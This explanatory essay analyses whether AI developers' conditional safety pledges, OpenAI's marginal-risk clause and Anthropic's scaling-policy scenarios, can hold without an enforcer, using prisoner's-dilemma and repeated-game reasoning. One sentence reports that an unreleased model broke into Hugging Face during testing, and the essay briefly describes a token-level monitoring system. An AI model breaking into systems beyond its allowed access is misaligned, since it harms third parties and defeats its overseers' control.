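# Safety pledges that AI developers may suspend when rivals relax: can they hold without an enforcer?

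## Conditional safety pledges and the competition between developers

A safety pledge is an AI developer's published promise to keep stated safeguards on its models, or to hold a model back until those safeguards are in place. The companies that build the most capable models write their own pledges. Some include a suspension clause, which lets the company relax its pledge under a stated condition, usually one about what competitors do.

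OpenAI published such a clause in April 2025, when it revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities it tests for and the safeguards it requires before releasing a model that has them. The announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), summarizes the clause: if a competitor at the frontier releases a high-risk system with weaker protection, "we may adjust our requirements".

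Keeping a safety pledge puts a developer at the greatest disadvantage when its rivals are not keeping theirs, and this clause allows OpenAI to relax its pledge in that situation. It is unclear whether a pledge that can be relaxed in response to competition restrains any developer.

### The parts of a conditional pledge

The full clause appears in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) under the heading "Marginal risk", meaning the risk that one more model adds to what other companies' models already create. The rationale is that once a rival's unguarded model exists, safeguards on OpenAI's model prevent less harm.

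A conditional safety pledge has five parts: a condition, a standard of evidence, a suspension, a floor and a resumption. The condition is the event that allows the developer to relax its pledge. OpenAI's condition is met if another developer builds or releases a system with "High" or "Critical" capability in biology and chemistry, in cybersecurity or in AI self-improvement, without comparable safeguards. High capability could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and Critical capability could create new ones. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

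The evidence is what the developer must establish before it acts. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that the condition holds, but the clause leaves that judgment to the company. Under the framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations on safeguards, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

The suspension is the period in which a developer relaxes its pledge, as the pledge's own clause allows. Before suspending, OpenAI must judge that doing so does not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and it must announce the suspension publicly. The floor is the minimum protection that the developer promises to keep during a suspension. OpenAI promises to stay more protective than its rival, so its floor can drop if the rival's safeguards weaken. Resumption is the return to the full pledge, and OpenAI's clause sets no date or test for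 it.

A developer that suspends its safety pledge keeps building with weaker safeguards than it promised, whereas one that pauses development stops or delays training or release, often to strengthen its safeguards. OpenAI's framework provides for both. When a model reaches Critical capability, the framework calls for a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards.

The well-known events of 2026 were development pauses. In August OpenAI said that it had paused two weeks of reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) meant to prepare models for deployment, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework. Its rival Anthropic later postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, Mathur reported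 in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Neither company was using a suspension clause, so restarting training after such a delay does not count as resuming a pledge.

### Two developers who meet once

Suppose there are only two developers, A and B, and both have promised the same safeguards. Each decides, without knowing the other's choice, whether to keep the pledge or relax it. The numbers below show how good each outcome is for a developer, counting revenue, market position and its own exposure to accidents. They are illustrative, and only their order and rough spacing matter. A's number comes first.

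| | B keeps the pledge | B relaxes |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the pledge** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A relaxes** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If developer B keeps its safety pledge, developer A gets a payoff of 3 by keeping its own and 5 by relaxing it. If B relaxes, A gets 0 by keeping its pledge and 1 by relaxing. Whatever B does, A does better by relaxing, and the same is true for B. Both therefore relax and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had kept their pledges. Talking beforehand does not help, because the more A trusts B's promise, the more confident A can be of getting 5 by breaking its own.

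Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and people in the industry describe it in much the same way. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) covered a petition in which more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies said that no single company could slow down alone under "intense competitive pressure". By September, AI executives and researchers were asking governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint across the field, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). These statements are decent evidence of how people at the companies see their position, but weaker evidence that the payoffs are actually those of a prisoner's dilemma, because it is also convenient for a competitor to believe that it cannot stop alone.

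Other models of AI races use different payoffs. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a game from earlier work in which two companies choose between Safe and Unsafe development. Each gets 1.0 in a round if both play Safe and 2.0 if both play Unsafe, while a lone Unsafe player gets 2.4 and a lone Safe player 0.6. Unsafe is again the better choice in each round whatever the rival does, but here both companies also get more when both play Unsafe than when both play Safe. The disadvantage of Unsafe comes later, as a growing private risk of a setback. A player might therefore hold back for fear of its own setback, without considering how the rival will respond.

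A race can also result from a lack of trust. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a frontrunner and a laggard, and allows the harm from losing control of a superintelligent system to exceed the benefit of winning. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute with the same elements. In one of its four possible cases, both sides would rather pause, but each fears that the other will exploit it. The table above represents that case if the payoff for relaxing alone falls from 5 to 2. Each developer then does best by keeping its pledge if its rival does (3 against 2), and still does best by relaxing if its rival relaxes (1 against 0). Two developers who could reassure each other would therefore not need threats to keep their pledges.

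The kind of game developers are in therefore depends on how dangerous the technology is. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two profit-maximising firms that choose how fast to develop while safety research advances at a fixed rate. When the leading firm gets too far ahead of safety, both face a risk of disaster that would end their profits for good. In the equilibria they focus on, where firms respond only to the current state of the race, the firms race if the risk is low and hold back if it is high. At intermediate risk, either outcome is possible, depending largely on what each firm expects of the other. These firms choose speed, not safeguards, but the same reasoning suggests that a developer gains a lot from relaxing its safeguards alone only if it does not much fear an accident. The table describes developers who do not fear one enough, which is the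 hard case for a safety pledge.

### Repetition and the discount factor

Developers release model after model, and each can look at what the other did last time before choosing again, so relaxing now may hurt a developer later. A developer could follow a trigger strategy, keeping its pledge until it sees a rival deviate (relax when the rival's own pledge does not allow it) and then retaliating by relaxing too, either for a set time or permanently.

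Whether the prospect of retaliation matters depends on how much a developer cares about later periods. The discount factor measures this. It is the weight that a developer puts on the next period against the present one, and it has two components. One is patience: suppose a payoff next period is worth 0.95 of the same payoff now. The other is the chance that there will be a next period in which the two still compete, say 0.7. Multiplied together they give

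0.95 × 0.7 = 0.665.

A payoff of 3 in the next period is then worth about 2.0 today, and the same payoff one period later is worth about 1.3. A payoff of 3 in every period, from now until the competition ends, is worth 3 / (1 − 0.665), or about 9. If the competition were certain to continue, the discount factor would be 0.95 and the same stream would be worth 60. Nearly all of the difference comes from the chance that the competition ends rather than from impatience.

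The competition could end in several ways. One developer might pull so far ahead that nothing the others do can hurt it, or a disaster might stop everyone, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. The first outcome would be more likely if AI systems could do all the work of AI research. A month's pause today puts a company about a month behind. Rodriguez (2026) argues in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that if a rival had such systems, the same pause might put the company several months behind, and the gap would keep growing. A developer that expects this has less reason to worry about later retaliation, because it may no longer be in a close race.

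Not knowing which round will be the last also helps the pledges hold, because it keeps the developers from reasoning backward from a known end. If both knew that the tenth round was the last, neither could later punish the other for relaxing in it, so both would relax. Nothing done in the ninth round could then change the tenth, so both would relax in the ninth too, and likewise in every earlier round.

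Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of people compete in a race with an uncertain end. It ran for at least five rounds and then stopped with probability 0.2 after each further round. The researchers had expected the size of the private risk and players' attitudes to risk to drive their choices, but the data supported neither expectation. In an exploratory analysis of 338 participants, the most robust predictor of an Unsafe choice was that the opponent had just made one. When a player was level in the race and had just played Safe, the odds of playing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played Unsafe. The analysis was unplanned and the participants were volunteers rather than companies, but the result suggests that people readily relax when a rival does. It is much less clear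 that anyone played Safe for fear of prompting a rival to relax, because participants chose Unsafe often in every version of the game, including the one where the private risk could reach 90%.

### Without a central enforcer: three grounds for belief

These pledges have no central enforcer, meaning that no body above the developers can order one of them to comply. Governments regulate some of the same practices. But when OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to address California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice, it described its Preparedness Framework as including practices that go beyond current legal requirements. And a regulator that only held a developer to its published text would still have to allow the developer to suspend the pledge under the conditions stated there.

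Even without an enforcer, a developer that relaxes its pledge can face consequences. Staff can object, and former staff can do so in public. Liberal.gr's *Η OpenAI θα αλλάξει τους μηχανισμούς ασφαλείας* (2025) relayed a report that twelve former OpenAI employees had filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, warning that its planned restructuring would encourage it to cut more corners on safety. Recruits and customers can go elsewhere. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asks people who join the company because of a responsible practice to tell the employers they turned down, and he claims that those employers then take more interest in the practice. Courts can become involved through securities law once a company has described its safety measures to investors. In the table, a penalty of more than 2 for any developer that relaxes would make keeping the pledge the better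 choice whatever the rival did. Public criticism and occasional resignations probably fall well short of that.

Outside enforcement is one reason an outsider might believe a pledge, and Amodei has asked for more of it. By Mathur's account, he wants regulators to have the power to block both the training and the release of models. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he has also proposed evaluators who work inside each company and check whether it does what it claims. These evaluators could report a broken pledge, but that alone would not give them the power to stop the breach.

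A pledge can also be self-enforcing, meaning that each developer keeps it because it would lose more than it gained by deviating, given how the others would respond. This requires no authority or goodwill, but rivals must be able to see a deviation and be willing to respond to it.

The remaining reason a developer might keep its pledge is its own values. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI declared that it would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control by building it. It also wrote that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other companies apply comparable standards, and that its September 2026 pause in training and evaluation came "at a real competitive cost". If so, a trigger strategy does not explain the pause, since OpenAI accepted a disadvantage without being able to see whether its rivals had done the same. Yet OpenAI also called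 for shared standards so that caution would not put a company at a disadvantage, which suggests that it does not expect values alone to be enough indefinitely.

Outsiders also have trouble checking such sacrifices. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* makes this complaint about Anthropic's delay, saying that nobody outside the company saw the original training date or will see the new one. Amodei says that Anthropic has given up revenue and parts of its lead for its mission. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator thezvi grants that the company sometimes accepts a near-term disadvantage to do the right thing, but says that at other times it does not.

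A developer's likely response when a rival relaxes depends on which of the three grounds supports its pledge. If outside enforcement is effective, the developer keeps its safeguards because it has to. If it acts on its values, it keeps them anyway and leaves its suspension clause unused. Its readiness to relax helps sustain the pledge only when the pledge is self-enforcing.

### A threat or an excuse

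On one reading, then, OpenAI's clause is a threat that deters rivals from relaxing. If OpenAI's pledge were unconditional, a competitor in the table could relax in every period and get 5 each time, while OpenAI got 0. With the clause, a rival that relaxes can expect OpenAI to follow, after which the rival gets 1. OpenAI would have a reason to carry out the threat, since it would then get 1 instead of 0. A threat has to be public to deter anyone, so on this reading it makes sense to publish the clause well before using it.

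The other reading is that the clause is an excuse prepared in advance. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, collected such reactions in the week the clause appeared. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, took it as a signal that nothing the companies say about safety is "carved in stone" and that competitive pressure governs their decisions. Rodriguez reads the clause similarly, but the rule she attributes to OpenAI, about having to cut corners if someone else does, is a paraphrase that leaves out the floor and the other limits. Tech Trenches said that an earlier Anthropic pledge, which applied only if every rival did the same, "never has to be kept" because some rival will always refuse.

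The table gives this suspicion some support. A developer does better by relaxing than by keeping its pledge, even when its rival has done nothing wrong, so a developer that wants the payoff of 5 needs only a justification. With many competitors, one will usually have weaker safeguards somewhere, and the company that would gain from suspending its pledge decides whether the evidence is good enough.

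The clause has no term on resuming safeguards. If it is meant to discipline a rival, the rival needs to know that OpenAI will restore its safeguards if the rival does, or it has little reason to do so. A company that only wanted permission to relax its safeguards would not need to include such a term.

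## What the developers' suspension clauses say

OpenAI's clause permits the company to weaken its safeguards when a rival's are weak. A developer can also promise to become more careful when its rivals do, or to hold back for as long as its lead is large enough. Anthropic's current policy has provisions of all three kinds. The kinds differ most in what the developer has promised when it cannot tell what its rivals are doing, which is probably most of the time.

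### OpenAI's four conditions

The clause in OpenAI's framework permits the company to weaken its safeguards but does not require it to. It applies only to the capability area in which the rival lacks comparable safeguards. If a rival's model lacked safeguards against hacking, for example, the clause would not allow OpenAI to weaken its protections against biological weapons.

OpenAI's announcement and its framework differ on what OpenAI must confirm about the rival. The announcement mentions only a release, whereas the framework also covers a system that a rival has developed but not released. Outsiders can test a released model but can learn much less about an unreleased one, so the framework extends the permission to the cases that OpenAI is least able to confirm.

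The public acknowledgment seems to mean that OpenAI would announce the change when it happens. The clause sets no notice period, and OpenAI need not name the rival or publish its evidence against that rival.

The condition that an adjustment must not meaningfully increase the overall risk is harder to interpret. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rival's unguarded model creates a risk of 10 in 1,000 a year, and that weaker safeguards at OpenAI would add 1 in 1,000. OpenAI could reasonably call that addition small. But if five developers each reasoned this way and added the same amount, the total risk would rise by half, to 15 in 1,000. None of them would have violated the condition, because it applies to each company's adjustment separately.

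Finally, OpenAI must share information to validate its claim to be more protective than the rival. This is the only one of the four conditions that requires OpenAI to give outsiders something to check. The condition assumes that one can rank two developers' safeguards, which may be difficult. The framework distinguishes safeguards against malicious users, safeguards against a model that causes harm on its own, and security controls against theft. A company could be better than its rival at refusing dangerous requests but worse at protecting its model from theft.

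The floor does rule out one kind of spiral. If every developer had adopted OpenAI's clause and started with comparable safeguards, none could relax first, because the clause allows it only when a rival lacks comparable safeguards. The decline could begin only with a developer that had made no such pledge or had broken it. The others could then lower their safeguards to just above that developer's level, so the least careful company would in effect set the floor for everyone.

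Rivals' conduct can also affect OpenAI's safeguards outside the clause. In deciding whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, the Safety Advisory Group considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", reviewing other companies' models that have crossed the same capability thresholds and any public evidence of how those models are protected. The framework does not specify how much weight this gets. A high baseline could presumably lead the group to accept weaker safeguards as sufficient. OpenAI would then not have to invoke the clause, acknowledge an adjustment or show that it was still ahead of the rival, because the clause's four conditions apply only to changes that the company treats as adjustments under it. OpenAI does promise to publish its reasoning for major deployments, so an attentive reader might notice such a change.

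### The rewrite of August 2026

OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework. The company said that most of the document dated from December 2023 and no longer fitted the systems it was building, as reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). One of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. Another, Astra, appeared to be close to the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

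No rewritten framework seems to have appeared by the start of December. On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model in *Path to Astra*, which linked to the April 2025 announcement as the company's framework. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out guidelines for the structured safety arguments that the company wants before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI wrote that it was working on a framework to codify these practices, but it did not call this the new Preparedness Framework. It was still rating models by the old levels in November, when CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported a second model at Critical.

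The most recent account, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), describes a safety review at each stage from research to external release. It keeps the Safety Advisory Group and the board committee, but only as bodies with which OpenAI "may" review its determinations. It does not introduce a new version of the framework, so the four conditions of April 2025 are probably still in force, alongside a growing set of practices that OpenAI has described in separate posts.

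The delay matters for the clause because OpenAI's 2025 framework leaves the safeguards for Critical models to be specified later, yet allows OpenAI to adjust them on the same four conditions as the safeguards for High models. OpenAI wrote then that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached the Critical level, but Astra seems to have reached it first. Anyone judging whether a rival's protection of a Critical model is "comparable" must therefore look for OpenAI's own standard outside the framework, in posts that OpenAI can replace at any time.

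### Anthropic's pledge before 2026

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to the policy's changelog, the second version, of October 2024, kept a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. In the current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic says that in its previous policy it promised to reduce its models' risks to acceptable levels "without regard to" whether other developers did the same.

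Anthropic's old pledge was more conditional than this suggests. The 2023 version allowed a substantial loosening in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. The October 2024 version went further and said Anthropic might lower its own required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. The reasoning was that Anthropic would then add little to the risk. It would have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and make the case to the US government for regulation.

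Anthropic had a downward-matching clause six months before OpenAI published its own, and both rest on the same reasoning about marginal risk. OpenAI's clause includes a promise to remain more protective than the rival, while Anthropic's earlier clause included a promise to lobby for regulation instead.

Anthropic also loosened its pledge in ways unrelated to rivals. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new safety level before it built models at the level below. In May 2025 it narrowed its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. Anthropic said the threats at that level did not warrant protection against such insiders. These changes show that a developer can relax its pledge by revising it, without using a suspension clause.

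### What version 3 changed

Version 3.0, a complete rewrite, took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem, because the overall risk depends on many developers. It argues that if one developer paused to put safeguards in place while the others carried on without strong ones, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. The developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the field, and the world might end up less safe. Anthropic adds that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

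Anthropic therefore divided its old pledge in two. One part contains plans that it expects to carry out whatever other companies do. The other contains more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which the company writes that it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally.

The gap between Anthropic's own commitments and the industry-wide recommendations depends on the danger. For models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing ASL-3 protections, which include filters that block dangerous requests, controls on who may bypass the filters, and security against theft. It expects to keep meeting the industry-wide recommendation for these models. The gap is much wider for models that could automate AI research. The recommendation for those is that a developer make a strong argument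 that nobody, including a team backed by a leading state, will become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. Anthropic plans ambitious security research, records of all critical AI development work, systematic tests of its models' behavior, and better internal attempts to defeat its own safeguards, but it does not guarantee that this will be enough.

Anthropic's plans thus set a different kind of floor from OpenAI's. A rival's carelessness does not lower it, because Anthropic intends to carry out its plans whatever the rival does. But the floor is only partly firm, because Anthropic sets many of its goals in a separate document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, and calls them public goals and "not hard commitments". The company will try not to weaken a goal merely because it is failing to reach it.

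Outsiders can at least follow what happens to these goals. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* archives each goal that the company has completed or meaningfully changed, along with the original wording. One goal from February 2026 was to build an internal method that finds ways around Anthropic's weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty program combined. Anthropic recorded it as completed on 6 October, almost three months early. A rival could use this kind of public record, although Anthropic grades the result itself.

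### The three scenarios of Appendix A

In Appendix A of the policy, Anthropic still promises to implement the stronger safeguards, or something close to them, in three scenarios that depend on its competitors.

The first two concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. Models cross it if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI is making progress dramatically faster. The second test requires Anthropic to observe or expect a doubling of the rate of progress, compared with the rate without significant help from AI. Because progress multiplies, models that would normally become 9 times better in a year, by some measure of effective scale, would instead become 9 × 9 = 81 times better, which is two years' progress in one. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial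 part of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely.

**Anthropic in the lead.** This scenario applies if Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will have one imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one. Anthropic promises to require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay development and deployment until it has that argument or no longer believes that it has a significant lead.

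Under this commitment, Anthropic needs "clear evidence" about its competitors before it must hold back, but it may stop as soon as it ceases to "believe" in its lead. OpenAI, by contrast, must confirm what its rival has done before it can relax. A delay also uses up the lead that justifies it. Mathur reported Amodei's estimate that leading American developers are often only a few months apart, and that Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind American ones. If Anthropic led its nearest rival by three months and the rival kept going, Anthropic could not delay for more than three months under this commitment, even if its safeguards took a year to build.

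OpenAI's 2018 Charter made a similar promise for the opposite case, in which the developer is behind. OpenAI said it would stop competing with, and start assisting, any value-aligned and safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence before it did. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. The promise would reduce competition when it was most intense, but OpenAI would first have to accept that a rival was both ahead and trustworthy, and a company in a close race has reasons to resist both conclusions.

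**Competitors with strong safety measures.** This commitment applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic then promises to match or exceed those competitors' overall protection, as far as it can tell, and to delay development and deployment until it can.

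This is upward matching, the closest Anthropic comes to promising to cooperate if everyone else does. But the condition is hard to meet because "all" rivals must provide strong evidence of their safety. If there are three rivals and each independently has an 80% chance of doing so, the chance that all three do is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. One careless or secretive competitor is enough to release Anthropic from the commitment, just as one careless competitor is enough to permit OpenAI to relax.

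Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its judgment. It also concedes that developers may disagree widely about what counts as good risk assessment, and it would prefer third parties to govern all the relevant companies. Until third parties do so, rivals that want the commitment to bind Anthropic have a reason to make their safety work easy for Anthropic to assess.

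Under its **general upleveling** commitment, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it is significantly better than Anthropic's equivalent and Anthropic could introduce it at comparable or lower cost. Anthropic does not promise to delay anything in the meantime. For example, OpenAI introduced a monitoring system in 2026. According to Constantin, it checks every token (a word or piece of a word that the model handles), aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and uses about 20% extra computing power. The commitment would call for an effort to build such a system if Anthropic had nothing as good and could build it at a similar cost, but not if it would cost Anthropic much more than it cost OpenAI.

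*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) uses "Race to the Top" to mean the pressure from recruits and customers that leads companies to copy one another's safety practices. The general upleveling scenario puts a small part of this into policy. It is the only one of the three scenarios that does not depend on highly capable models, so it could apply at any time.

### The case that the scenarios leave out

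Appendix A does not cover the most likely situation, in which several developers are close together and at least one has weak or undisclosed safeguards. Anthropic would then not be clearly in the lead, and it would lack strong evidence about all of its competitors. It makes no commitment to delay here, although it writes that it would strongly consider a pause even where no scenario applies. Its postponement of training to January was a voluntary pause of this kind.

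OpenAI's pledge has a different default, which matters when two developers cannot see each other's safeguards. If both have OpenAI's clause, both must keep their full pledges, because neither can confirm that the other has relaxed. Under Anthropic's commitment on competitors with strong safety measures, neither would have to delay, because neither has strong evidence that the other is careful. Either developer may do more than its text requires, but if both do only what is required, the payoffs in the earlier table are 3 each with OpenAI's clause and 1 each with Anthropic's.

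Anthropic has a separate procedure for continuing despite the danger. Every three to six months, it publishes a Risk Report, in which it must explain why the benefits of its models justify their risks. If the industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by pointing to the risks that other developers' systems pose anyway, it must also compare its capabilities and safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected its decision, and describe both the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who administers the policy, cannot approve the report alone. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of Anthropic's directors, must also approve it.

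This procedure is what remains of the 2024 downward-matching clause. It is stricter in some respects, because two further bodies have to agree and the company has to make its case again in each new report for as long as it relies on the argument. But it contains no promise to stay more protective than the competitor. Anthropic may also change its safeguards between reports, as long as it tracks noteworthy changes and tries hard to avoid lasting changes that significantly increase risk. It generally reports such changes in the next Risk Report, so competitors might not learn of a change until months later.

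### A threshold that has moved

Anthropic revised the policy four times between February and July 2026. The versions of April 29 and May 26 strengthened the Trust's role in external review and redefined the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The versions of April 2 and July 8 both changed the threshold for automated AI research, and thus when Anthropic's commitments on highly capable models begin to apply.

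In the July revision, version 3.4, Anthropic decided that the threshold is not crossed if AI tools greatly speed up research but other sources of progress slow down enough to keep the overall pace the same. Its reason was that this situation gives no strong reason to expect a runaway acceleration. The argument is sensible, but it means that a company could depend heavily on AI for its research and still not have a highly capable model in the policy's sense. Anthropic admits that the threshold has been hard to define.

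Four months later the company reached the threshold, but the way it did so leaves the status of Appendix A unclear. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares Anthropic's filings for its stock market listing. On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier it had published a safety assessment of Mythos 5.2, its newest released model. It did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it called this uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the assessment concerns a single model and the statement to investors concerns the direction of the company's research.

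Appendix A, however, refers to models. Anthropic defines a model as highly capable if it concludes that the model crosses the threshold, but one of the two ways to cross it is a change in the pace of progress, which is not a property of any one model. The lead scenario also covers a highly capable model that Anthropic will develop "imminently", and an expectation about future models might satisfy that condition. The filing does not identify the models or give a date, and Anthropic was still evaluating the implications of its determination. Even if Anthropic will soon have such a model, it would have to delay only if it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon follow.

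The evidence was close enough for reasonable people to disagree. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic put the acceleration below a factor of 2. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and had access to the unredacted report, calculated that Anthropic's figures implied 1.97. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, but most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking it had not. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a further report on where the company stands in relation to its policy. Zinner still linked to version 3.4 as the current policy on 12 November, and no later version seems to have appeared by December.

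### The clauses side by side

The table compares OpenAI's clause with the three Anthropic provisions that affect whether the company goes ahead or delays. It omits general upleveling, which never requires a delay.

| | OpenAI: marginal risk | Anthropic: marginal risk | Anthropic: in the lead | Anthropic: competitors with strong safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Kind** | Matches downward | Matches downward | Depends on own lead | Matches upward |
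| **Condition** | A rival builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | Industry-wide risk is high, and rivals' risks help justify going ahead | Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and no rival soon will | All rivals with such models can make strong safety arguments |
| **Judge** | Leadership, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; also board and Trust if rivals' risks play a major role | Anthropic; the Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy | Anthropic; the Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy |
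| **Evidence** | "Rigorously confirm" | Written comparison with competitors | "Clear evidence" | "Strong evidence" |
| **Notice** | Public acknowledgment | Risk Report, with possible redactions | None specified | None specified |
| **Floor** | More protective than the rival | Anthropic's own plans | Anthropic's own plans | Anthropic's own plans |
| **Time limit** | None | None, but each Risk Report must renew the case | None | None |
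| **Promise of resumption** | None | None | Implied if the scenario returns | Implied if the scenario returns |

The row for time limits contains only Anthropic's regular reports. No company has promised that a suspension will end after, for example, six months unless it can justify an extension. The row for resumption is nearly empty too. Anthropic's commitments apply whenever a scenario holds, so they resume if the scenario returns. OpenAI's clause has no equivalent.

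The gaps in the notice requirements help Anthropic more than its rivals. If Anthropic decides that it no longer has a significant lead, it can end a delay without a specific announcement. A competitor that saw Anthropic resume training would not know whether it had completed its safety argument or no longer believed its lead was significant.

### The dispute over the February 2026 change

Critics object that Anthropic made its pledge conditional only when keeping it was about to become expensive. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reproduces complaints by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin. One is that version 3 of the policy abandoned unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when the company cannot give enough assurance about the risks. Calvin also considers a separate "frontier compliance framework" weaker than the policy and says it has no binding provisions on models that Anthropic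 uses internally.

The 2024 passage partly answers the objection. Anthropic had reserved the right to lower its safeguards in response to a rival more than a year before the rewrite, so anyone who read the policy closely knew that the pledge was conditional. But version 3 also reversed the default. Anthropic previously owed the full safeguards unless a rival's behavior gave it grounds to lower them, whereas it now owes the equivalent of those safeguards only if its lead or its competitors' good behavior triggers the obligation. The collective-action argument justifies some exception for when others do not hold back, but it does not by itself justify releasing Anthropic from the full safeguards when it does not know whether they are holding back.

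One answer to this rests on a forecast. If Anthropic expected at least one careless competitor to be near the frontier whenever the pledge began to bind, the exception would nearly always have applied, and calling it an exception would have misled people. On that view, Version 3 is more candid, because Anthropic now publishes what it intends to do alone in one column and what it thinks safety requires in another, so readers can see the gap. Whether the forecast was right depends on how competitors would have responded if Anthropic had kept its pledge, and the rewrite removed the chance to find out.

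Amodei defends a similar position. He considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and because he believes that it can be built safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that powerful AI could not be built safely. This promise does not mention competitors, and it goes further than the policy, in which Anthropic declines to commit unilaterally to the safeguards it recommends. However, only Anthropic can tell whether the condition for stopping has been met.

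He also replied to Calvin with a list of decisions in which Anthropic had given something up, including filtering biological requests, delaying the release of its Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. thezvi accepts that Anthropic gave up a lot, but suspects that other considerations forced several of the decisions. The list is fair evidence about the company's values. It is less useful to a competitor deciding how far to rely on the written policy, because the board can amend the policy after consulting the Trust and doesn't have to publish the new version before the day it takes effect.

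## When the prospect of retaliation keeps a pledge in force

A developer that relaxes its safeguards while its rival keeps the pledge gains immediately but loses later, when the rival relaxes too. In the two-developer example, it gets 5 instead of 3 in the first period, a gain of 2, and then 1 instead of 3 in each period of retaliation, a loss of 2 per period. Whether the pledge is self-enforcing depends on how long the retaliation lasts and how much the developer cares about those later periods. This reasoning assumes that the rival notices a deviation by the next period, does not mistake innocent conduct for a deviation, and follows through on retaliation.

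### Permanent and temporary retaliation

Let c be a developer's payoff per period when both keep the pledge, d its payoff when it relaxes alone, p its payoff when both relax, and δ its discount factor. Keeping the pledge for as long as the competition continues is worth c/(1 − δ). If the rival retaliates permanently, a developer that deviates gets d once and p in every later period. It does at least as well by keeping the pledge if

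c/(1 − δ) ≥ d + δp/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) and collecting the terms in δ gives

δ ≥ (d − c)/(d − p).

In the example, the right-hand side is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5, and the developers' discount factor of 0.665 exceeds it. Keeping the pledge is worth about 9.0 to each developer, and deviating is worth about 7.0.

The margin is small. If the chance that the competition continues falls from 0.7 to 0.5, the discount factor falls to 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475. Keeping the pledge is then worth 5.7 and deviating 5.9, so the pledge fails. The break-even chance is about 0.53. Harsher retaliation would not help, because a developer can always get at least 1 per period by relaxing, and permanent retaliation already reduces its payoff to 1.

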